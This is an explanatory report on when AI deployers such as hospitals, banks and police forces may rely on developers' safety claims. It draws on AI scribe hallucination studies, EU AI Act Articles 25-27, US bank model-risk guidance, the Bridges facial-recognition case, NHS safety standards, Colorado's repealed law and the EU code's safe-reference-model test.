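# When AI deployers may rely on a developer's own safety work

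## What it means to rely on an AI developer's safety work

An organisation relies on an AI developer's safety work when it accepts the developer's claim about a model as a reason to use the model, without repeating the check behind the claim. The claim might be that the model refuses certain requests, that doctors have reviewed its answers, or that the company will warn customers when something goes wrong. Most organisations that use AI did not build it and cannot look inside it, so they cannot repeat such checks. There are many such organisations, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

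### From the developer to the hospital

Medical note-taking illustrates how the work is divided between developers and deployers. An ambient scribe is a program that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, describe one built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. The company Nabla trained Whisper further on medical language and made a tool that transcribes and summarises visits. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using it.

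OpenAI is the developer here, the organisation that builds a model and supplies it to others (called a "provider" in EU law). Nabla is the integrator, which builds a product on the developer's model and sells it. The hospital is the deployer, which in its own work uses a system that someone else built.

OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". The model sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke, known as hallucinations, and computer scientists counted 187 in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets. That is a low rate per snippet, but Nabla estimated that its tool had already transcribed seven million visits. Nabla's retrained version may have done better or worse than the original. Nabla's managers said that they knew of the problem and were working on it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But Nabla, the integrator, had designed the tool to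 erase the original audio, for what its technology chief called "data safety reasons". Hospitals deploying the tool therefore lost their best means of checking the notes, which was to compare them with what patients had actually said.

The chains have become more changeable in the two years since the Whisper story, and a hospital at the end of one may keep the same product while the model underneath changes. OpenAI (2026) names Abridge and Ambience among the companies that build clinical documentation tools on its models. Abridge has compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the older GPT-5.2 on its own measure of clinical quality. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that Abridge is also training its own model with the chip maker NVIDIA, and that it is rolling out its platform across all of Northwestern Medicine.

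### Why a safe model can be unsafe in use

A model is the trained component that takes an input, such as a recording or a text, and returns an output. The system in use is everything that turns this output into a consequence. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) include the data pipelines, the user interface, the logs, procurement, the people who review outputs and the incentives they work under. Benchmark scores describe the model. Kroll and colleagues accept that good scores are necessary but point out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

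Their example from aviation resembles the deployer's problem. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence. That record may have been accurate, but it was evidence about a different aircraft. The version in the MAX-8 differed in important ways, and nobody had told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year.

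Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) produced something similar on a small scale with AI medical scribes in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. Three medical students acted out five scripted consultations in Spanish and English, and the one playing the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. The researchers ran the recordings through two commercial scribes, one of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eleven of the mistakes appeared in one scribe's notes and twelve in the other's. In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes' notes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding.

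A test of English transcription might have missed this error, since the clinician did say those words. The error came from combining the tool with an interpreter, so a developer that tests only on conversations in one language will not find it. The study is small, and it used played-back audio and product versions from August 2025. The count also depends on how one classifies false denials like this one. Without them, Rabotin and colleagues put the totals at nine and eleven. The study still shows a kind of failure that a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would want to know about before signing a contract.

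*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety work on the model itself "upstream" and safety work on the product in its setting "downstream". It gives the example of a humanoid robot, which needs limits on its force when it handles frail people in a care home. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance starts. Safety engineers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one operating environment. Some car-industry standards allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this hard even for an electric motor, because an engineer must consider every arrangement of motors and wheels that a customer might choose. The developer of a general-purpose language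 model has far more possible uses to consider.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful safety question without first specifying the context. Their argument mainly concerns misuse. For example, a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, and a model that drafts the text has no access to the page behind the link. They grant that the argument is weaker for other failures, such as bias, and that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. For those outputs, a developer's test of the model settles much of the safety question for every deployer.

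### Who knows what

The question of reliance arises because no party in the chain has all the information needed to judge safety. The developer has the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour), the training data, the test records and the specialist staff. If it hosts the model, it can also monitor queries. The deployer knows who the users are, what state the data is in, which dialects the patients speak and what harm a wrong dose in a note would cause.

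Kalkar and colleagues describe the same division and add that the deployer's half is often missing too, because nobody collects it. They cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its own algorithmic system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time.

Doctors face a milder form of this problem. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a medical group that tried an AI scribe reports that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary. The group instead had its clinicians audit a random selection of their own notes. An audit like this can catch an invented symptom if the clinician remembers that the patient didn't mention it, but it can't show how the model would behave after an update or whether the developer already knows of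 a fault that the clinic hasn't yet encountered.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some organisations that deploy AI lack effective safety measures, and audits of organisational safety are uncommon. A deployer that rejects the developer's evidence may therefore not have better evidence of its own.

### What a deployer can rely on

Safety management is the developer's standing set of rules, roles and decisions for finding and reducing risk. A typical claim is that an internal group reviews the evidence before the company releases a model. OpenAI makes such a claim in its framework for severe risks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades. Under this framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and "may opt to" obtain independent expert opinion. This wording gives a deployer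 reason to believe that OpenAI has a review procedure, but not that an outsider took part in the review of any particular model.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. For example, OpenAI claims that its GPT-5.2 models outperform earlier ones on HealthBench, a set of medical scenarios scored with rubrics written by physicians, but it warns against reading the scores as percentage accuracy. A hospital buying an AI scribe wants to know how often its notes leave out a symptom, which a HealthBench score doesn't measure.

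Incident handling covers how the developer detects, reports and repairs failures after release. When Burke and Schellmann asked about Whisper, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in its model updates. This reply gives a deployer little to rely on, because it includes no deadline and no promise to tell hospitals anything. A usable claim would state which failures the developer reports, to whom and how fast.

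Evidence for all these claims comes in two forms. Product evidence is a result about a particular model or system, such as an error rate. Process evidence shows how the developer works, including how it tracks versions, how competent its staff are, and what it does after an incident. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* directs hospitals to ask the supplier for both kinds, including error and omission rates, validation by the kind of people who will use the product, and the supplier's procedure for serious incidents. If the supplier is an integrator, the hospital gets claims about the underlying model second-hand.

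Developers often present process evidence and product evidence side by side, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries have reviewed over 600,000 model outputs. This is process evidence. It shows effort and expertise but doesn't include an error rate. The HealthBench result is product evidence about GPT-5.2. If an integrator moves its product to GPT-5.5, that score no longer describes what the hospital is using, though OpenAI probably still employs physicians as reviewers. Process evidence stays current for longer, but a clinician can learn much less from it about a particular note.

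### Trust, liability and hired testers

Relying on a developer's safety work means accepting one claim, for a stated version and a stated use. This is narrower than trust, which is an attitude towards a company and tends to spread from one product to the next. Kalkar and colleagues want the same restriction on independent evaluators' findings, which they think should never apply to a developer or a brand "in the abstract". A hospital might accept OpenAI's word on how it secures stored data but reject its medical scores as irrelevant. Official lists can lead readers to confuse reliance with trust. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and endorses none of the suppliers.

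Legal liability is separate from whether a deployer has good reason to believe a developer's claim. NHS England warns that a hospital trust may owe its patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it may have to pay for a harm even if it can pursue the supplier afterwards. A hospital can therefore have excellent reasons for believing a claim and still be liable if the claim is false. A contract that makes the supplier pay for errors is also no evidence that errors are rare.

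A deployer can also have someone else run a test without relying on the developer. If a hospital hires a laboratory to test an AI scribe on recordings from the hospital's own clinics, this counts as the hospital's own check because the hospital chose the question, the setting and the standard for passing. In a developer's evaluation, the developer made those choices, usually before it had heard of the hospital.

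### Three positions

Some hold that deployers should always check for themselves. Kroll and colleagues do not put it that strongly, but they warn that taking a low failure rate as given, especially from the manufacturer, creates a false sense of control. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists misplaced trust in vendors' assurances among five recurring patterns of failure. NHS England goes part of the way by telling hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But a small clinic has neither the staff nor the access to check very much.

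Others would let deployers rely on a developer's safety work under certain conditions. Kalkar and colleagues write that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on the use. If one model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, only the screening may call for an independent evaluation. Microsoft's policy is also conditional. When it deploys other companies' AI applications, its staff assess the provider's documentation, review the risks of the particular deployment and monitor the application after launch. Most of the disagreement is about what the conditions should be and who can tell whether a developer meets them.

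A third camp places the main duty on developers, who can fix a fault once for everybody. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said that Whisper's hallucinations seemed solvable if the company made fixing them a priority. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more modestly that some safety measures belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the harmful ones. But even a developer that accepted the whole duty would need deployers to tell it how the system is used, such as the hospital reporting that many of its patients speak through an interpreter.

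## What laws and supervisors let a deployer leave to the developer

A deployer can often use the developer's work to meet legal duties that depend on facts about the product, such as its accuracy in tests, but it usually has to meet duties that depend on its own setting, such as who checks the output at night, without the developer's help.

Lawmakers occasionally leave a whole question to the developer. The European Union did so in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act, its general law on AI, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, the act will ban AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer will break the ban by selling a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer will break it only by using a system to produce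 the material. According to the preamble, a company that uses an image generator for lawful work commits no breach, even if the developer failed to install adequate safeguards.

The safety of a tool for triage, lending or policing depends much more on the setting, and the rules for such tools are less clear-cut.

### Ordinary deployers under Article 26

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment before sale. A tool that ranks emergency patients is on the list, so it is a better example here than an AI scribe that only drafts notes, which may not be high-risk.

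Before selling the triage tool, its provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy and write instructions for use. It must also complete a conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a system meets the act's requirements. If an integrator builds the tool on another company's model, the integrator will usually count as the provider. The hospital does not have to repeat any of this work, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not require it to retest the product.

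Under Article 26, the hospital must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must monitor the tool, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell patients that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform both the provider and the authorities.

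The hospital relies on the developer most when it follows the instructions, which the law requires it to do. But accepting a developer's claim can give the deployer something new to check. Suppose the instructions state that the triage tool is reliable only when nurses have entered a blood pressure reading. The hospital may accept that limit without testing it, but it then has to find out how often its own nurses skip the reading on a busy night, because the hospital has the legal duty concerning input data.

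For some other duties, the developer's information helps but is not enough. A hospital that must carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks in handling personal data) has to use the information that came with the system, but it must also describe its own handling of patients' records. Article 4 already obliges deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the context of use and the people affected. The Omnibus softened this duty, so deployers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A developer's training course could help, but it is unlikely to cover how a particular emergency department works.

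### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can lose the right to leave product testing to someone else. Under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. This means a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the act or alters the intended purpose.
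- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital could easily give a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose by buying it to draft letters and then having staff use it to rank emergency patients. The chatbot's developer would not have assessed it for triage, and the hospital would have to carry out the conformity assessment required of a company selling a triage tool.

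The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. Articles 25 and 26 give an ordinary deployer no comparable right to test access.

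An original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception could remove much of the help, because a developer can withhold its documentation by adding one sentence to its terms. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" resembles such a sentence, although a court might want something more explicit. The exception is defensible, since a developer is unlikely to have tested for a use it never agreed to. But the hospital that repurposed the chatbot must then meet all of a provider's duties with very little evidence.

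Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus made breaches of these rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The hospital is not a party to the agreement, so it gets only what the integrator chooses, or has promised, to pass on.

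### Borrowing an impact assessment under Article 27

Article 27 contains the act's most explicit permission to rely on a developer's work. It requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. It therefore applies to a public hospital's triage tool, but not to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

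The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the required contents. The deployer must describe the following:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people likely to be affected "in the specific context"
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information from the provider
- how it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use
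- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

Paragraph 2 lets the deployer, "in similar cases", rely on earlier fundamental rights assessments or on existing impact assessments by the provider. The article does not define "similar", which could be read in at least three ways.

On a loose reading, two cases are similar if the product and its general purpose are the same, so any hospital using the triage tool for triage could adopt the provider's assessment. This fits badly with the list of what an assessment must contain. A provider doesn't know how one hospital handles complaints, and it can't describe the people affected "in the specific context" if it has never seen that context. The loose reading would, however, spare small public bodies a good deal of work, and under a stricter test the permission might almost never apply, because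 a provider writes for a typical customer.

A strict reading would require the same process, similar patients, the same kind of oversight and the same remedies. A neighbouring hospital's assessment might meet these requirements, but a provider's general assessment almost never would. This is awkward for the strict reading, because the paragraph expressly mentions assessments by providers.

The best reading of the text probably takes the items one at a time. The hospital could adopt the provider's analysis of how the tool fails and whom those failures tend to hurt, after checking that its own patients resemble the ones the provider had in mind, and write the rest itself. The Omnibus takes this approach to data protection impact assessments. Where one already covers part of what Article 27 requires, the deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant sections.

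Rabotin and colleagues played AI scribes recordings with a faulty interpreter, which show how much depends on comparing the provider's assessment with the deployer's own use. Suppose a triage tool takes its information from a spoken conversation, and its provider assessed only conversations in one language. A hospital where many patients speak through an interpreter could rely on much of that assessment, but not on the part about mistaken symptoms, because its patients face a risk that the provider never considered.

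Official guidance may not soon settle how much a deployer can copy from the developer. The amended act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, but the same list does not include Article 27. The Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for deployers, and its questions may determine in practice how much they can copy. Even a deployer that copies heavily normally has to send the results to the national market surveillance authority under its own name.

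Some lawyers regard these rules as a minimum. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that public authorities may examine a system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use it, and that the provider could not challenge either decision under EU internal market law. If this is right, a hospital can refuse to rely on a provider's assessment even when the cases are plainly similar. The argument rests on an analogy with case law on the free movement of goods, which courts might not accept.

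The deployer must carry out an assessment for the first use, and after that must update the information if it "considers" that any of the listed elements has changed or gone out of date. The article sets no review interval, and a new model version does not automatically trigger an update. The hospital would need to revise its assessment if it extended the tool from adults to children, removed the nurse who reviews the rankings at night, or received a new version that altered the risks the provider describes. The trigger is weak because it depends on the deployer's own opinion, and a deployer that never checks may never consider anything out of date. However, Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, which makes a failure to check harder to excuse.

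### The dates after the Omnibus

None of the duties in Articles 25 to 27 applies yet. The Omnibus moved their start date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that belong to regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The fundamental rights assessment concerns only Annex III systems, so that duty starts on 2 December 2027.

Older systems have much longer to comply. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, the act applies to that type and model only after its design changes significantly. A hospital that buys the hundredth copy in 2029 therefore benefits from the sale of the first copy in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A public hospital that installs a triage tool this year may therefore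 have almost four years before it must produce a fundamental rights assessment. A private bank that uses an old credit-scoring system may never have to produce one unless the system's design changes significantly.

If an integrator replaces the third-party model its product runs on, that may be a significant change in design and bring the whole product under the act. Deployers have a reason to ask about this before accepting an upgrade.

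### Vendor models in American banks

US bank supervisors dealt with the same problem long before language models, because banks have bought credit scores and risk models from outside companies for decades. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates.

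The section on vendors in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies the principles of model risk management to products a bank buys, while acknowledging that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods to itself. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance. It should also monitor the model, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and document and justify any customisation. The section also calls for validation of vendor products "either by internal or outside parties".

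The text doesn't settle whether the vendor itself counts as an outside party. The guidance elsewhere describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective, and a vendor judging its own product would struggle to meet that description. But the quality of a validation is supposed to depend on its rigour, not on the bank's organisational structure. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes this as a notable shift from the older guidance, which dealt in detail with separate reporting lines. A bank could perhaps defend using a rigorous vendor study to judge whether a model's design makes sense. It would be harder to defend using one to show that the model predicts defaults among the bank's own borrowers, since the vendor may never have seen their data.

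The 2011 guidance told banks to require evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, along with appropriate test results, and to plan for the vendor ending support. The new vendor section contains neither instruction. This gives banks more freedom to decide how much evidence is enough, but a bank that wants more from a reluctant vendor can no longer cite the instruction to require it.

How much a bank should do depends on what is at stake. For a model with little effect on its business decisions, the bank may only need to record that the model exists, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important. If the bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. This approach is more graduated than the AI Act's, which attaches most of its duties to a fixed list of uses.

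SR 26-2 is not binding. Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. A bank that relied on a vendor's claims and lost heavily therefore could not count on the guidance to protect it. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models.

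A larger gap is that the guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, if it is neither generative nor agentic, but not a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. For the chatbot, the agencies refer banks to their general risk management and governance practices. So the most detailed supervisory text on vendor models does not directly address how far a bank can accept OpenAI's tests.

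The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) notes that such a request imposes no new rules and only helps the agencies decide whether to take further action. The article, which draws partly on unnamed sources, also points to closer questioning of banks.

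### A police force that never checked

An English case shows what can happen when a public body has only the developer's assurance. South Wales Police used live facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC to compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found partly in his favour in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The court held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient.

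The finding relevant to reliance concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A witness from NEC testified that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups. NEC withheld the details for commercial reasons, and an expert witness for Bridges explained that nobody could assess the software for bias without them.

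The police had some figures of their own on false alerts. But the system almost immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match the watchlist, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowds that had passed the cameras or could work out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. Hospitals had much the same problem because Nabla chose to erase consultation recordings.

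The court held that the force had breached its duty because it had never tried to find out, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not help the police meet their duty, which was "non-delegable". Having an officer check each match before acting on it was not enough either.

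The court accepted that the duty requires only reasonable steps to find out what the public body does not yet know. The police did not have to run the tests themselves, and good evidence from an independent tester might have been enough. The duty binds only public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so a supermarket with the same cameras would not owe it. But if a vendor refuses to disclose anything, a police force's only safe options seem to be finding someone able to test the system from outside or choosing a different product.

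### Two safety cases in the NHS

The National Health Service in England divides the work more neatly, with two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. The versions issued in 2018 both require a process for managing clinical risk, a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a suitably experienced and professionally registered clinician, and takes responsibility for the work.

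The manufacturer of an AI scribe might record in its hazard log that the product sometimes leaves out a symptom, and explain what it has done to make this rarer. The hospital must ensure that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129, and can then rely on the log to identify that hazard. The hospital's own safety case under DCB0160 must cover what happens when the scribe leaves out a symptom. If the manufacturer relies on clinicians to catch omissions by reviewing every note, the hospital has to judge whether its clinicians have time to do so.

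The hospital can therefore rely on the manufacturer's findings but is not permitted to adopt the manufacturer's conclusion as its own. This rule is clearer than the AI Act's reference to "similar cases", because even a deployer that closely resembles the last customer writes its own safety case in addition to the manufacturer's. This repeats work, and a small practice may find it hard to spare a qualified clinician to do it. A second document also doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, since a hospital could copy the manufacturer's hazard log and change the title without checking the contents.

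### Colorado's abandoned rule for small deployers

Colorado came closest to letting small organisations rely outright on a developer's assessment. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have avoided both if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on its own data, and gave consumers the developer's impact assessment. That assessment had to contain information "substantially similar" to what the deployer would otherwise have had to write. A small landlord could have checked this without knowing much about AI, because it would have meant comparing the contents of two documents.

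Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before the rule took effect, and replaced it with a narrower law. The new law drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no exemption for small deployers, who no longer have assessments to be exempted from. Small and large deployers therefore have the same, lighter duties.

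Those duties apply when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The developer must describe to the deployer the system's intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as the developer knows, the categories of data it was trained on. The developer must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and notify the deployer of material updates within a reasonable time. If it withholds information that the deployer needs for its own disclosures, it must say so.

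The deployer must notify people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data used. It must provide these product details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them, so the law openly allows it to rely on the developer here. The deployer must also offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable, and the developer's documents cannot substitute for that review. The reviewer must look at the relevant evidence, have authority to change the decision and not simply defer to the output.

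The law is stricter about liability for discrimination. Courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract that makes one company cover the other's liability for discriminatory acts the other committed is generally void, so an employer usually can't make its vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination, although it may still take out insurance.

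The law will change little for most hospitals in the state, because health-care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the new duties. They must still give patients a general notice and follow the rules on decisions about employment and financial assistance. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The trade publication LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement of both the old law and the new one until 14 days after it rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file.

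### Which duties allow reliance

In the table, "in part" means that the developer's work can supply some of the evidence but the deployer has to add its own.

| Duty | May the deployer rely on the developer? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU: test a high-risk system and assess its conformity before sale | Yes | The deployer has not become the provider under Article 25 |
| EU: build in safeguards against illegal intimate images | Yes | The deployer does not use the system to make them |
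| EU: oversee staff use, check input data and monitor (Article 26) | No | The developer's instructions guide the work |
| EU: carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | In part | The case is "similar", and the deployer updates the assessment when circumstances change |
| EU: meet a provider's duties after changing a system (Article 25) | In part | The original provider has not clearly ruled out high-risk use |
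| US banks: understand and validate a vendor model (SR 26-2) | In part | Someone suitably independent reviews it; the guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI |
| US banks: compare a vendor model's outputs with real outcomes (SR 26-2) | In part | The results show that the model suits the bank's own use; same limits on the guidance |
| British public bodies: consider possible discrimination (*Bridges*) | In part | The body takes reasonable steps to find out, and an unverified assurance is not enough |
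| NHS: identify hazards in the product (DCB0129) | Yes | The hospital makes sure that the manufacturer complies |
| NHS: make the safety case for local use (DCB0160) | In part | The hospital's own clinical safety officer takes responsibility |
| Colorado: give people details of the system after an adverse decision | Yes | The developer has supplied the details |
| Colorado: offer human review of an adverse decision | No | The deployer offers it where commercially reasonable |

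## Proposed conditions for relying on a developer

Laws that let a deployer use a developer's safety work, such as Article 27 of the AI Act, rarely specify how good that work has to be. More detailed tests exist in a European code for AI developers, in Microsoft's internal rules, in financial auditing and in an American trial scheme for medical software. These tests were not written for cases like a hospital buying an AI scribe, so they need some adapting.

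### Comparing a new model with a safe one

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most precise of these tests. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) presents the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models and covers "systemic" risks, which include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

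The chapter sets out when a company may skip part of its safety work because a similar model has already passed. It places no duties on deployers, but it is a useful template here.

The test is in Appendix 2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A company first needs a "safe reference model". A model can serve as one, for a particular systemic risk, under these conditions:

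- Its developer has completed the chapter's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the Commission's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 meets this condition automatically.
- The company has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, its capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (such as the tools it can use) and its safety mitigations.
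- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The company must then show that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference:

- It foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model could bring about the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk. The company may ignore negligible measurement error and small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
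- It knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

Suppose a developer has assessed the cyber risks of a large model and then releases a smaller, cheaper version. If the small model has the same safeguards and scores lower on hacking tests, it may well qualify. But if the developer has also given it new tools for operating a computer, someone might be able to misuse it in a way that was impossible with the large model. It would then fail the first condition, however low its scores.

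The appendix applies to one risk at a time and compares individual model versions. A model can therefore be a safe reference for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. Deployers should likewise rely on a developer's safety work only for the specific risk and model version it covers.

If the company lacks information about the reference model, or if its measurements are uncertain, it must also build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The appendix gives no figure for this margin, but a company could require the new model to score further below the reference model. For example, if the reference model solves 40 percent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, a company that built both models might accept a new one that solves 39 percent, while a company that knows the reference model only from its documents might accept no more than 30 percent.

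A reference model can lose its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks were not acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete all the work it had skipped. That may be a reasonable time for arranging new tests, but a hospital that had lost its evidence for a scribe's safety would want some temporary protection much sooner, such as a second reader for each note.

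The automatic pass for older models is the weakest part of the test. It spares developers from reassessing every model they had already released, but a model that was on sale in June 2025 was not necessarily safe. The other two conditions still apply, so the pass alone does not make an old model a safe reference.

A developer normally has to arrange independent external evaluations and, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, publish a summary of its report on the model. Neither duty applies to a model that is similarly safe or safer. A deployer that moves to such a model may therefore find less published evidence about it than about its predecessor, and would have to go back to the reference model's report and ask the developer how it compared the two models.

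A hospital that used this template would have to reverse the benchmark condition. Under the code, a higher score is a warning because a model that is better at hacking can do more harm. With an AI scribe, the danger is that the model is worse at its job, so a hospital comparing a new version with the one it has used for a year should require that the new version invent and omit symptoms no more often than the old one. An integrator that moves to a stronger model could easily pass the hospital's test and fail the code's, because the improvement that makes the notes more accurate may also make the model more useful to an attacker.

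### Why API access usually fails the visibility condition

Most deployers reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the outputs. They never have a copy of the model. Many have even less direct access, because an integrator's product sends the requests for them.

The code presumes that a company has sufficient visibility only if it built the reference model itself or has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment, "including the model parameters" (the weights). A deployer with only API access meets neither condition.

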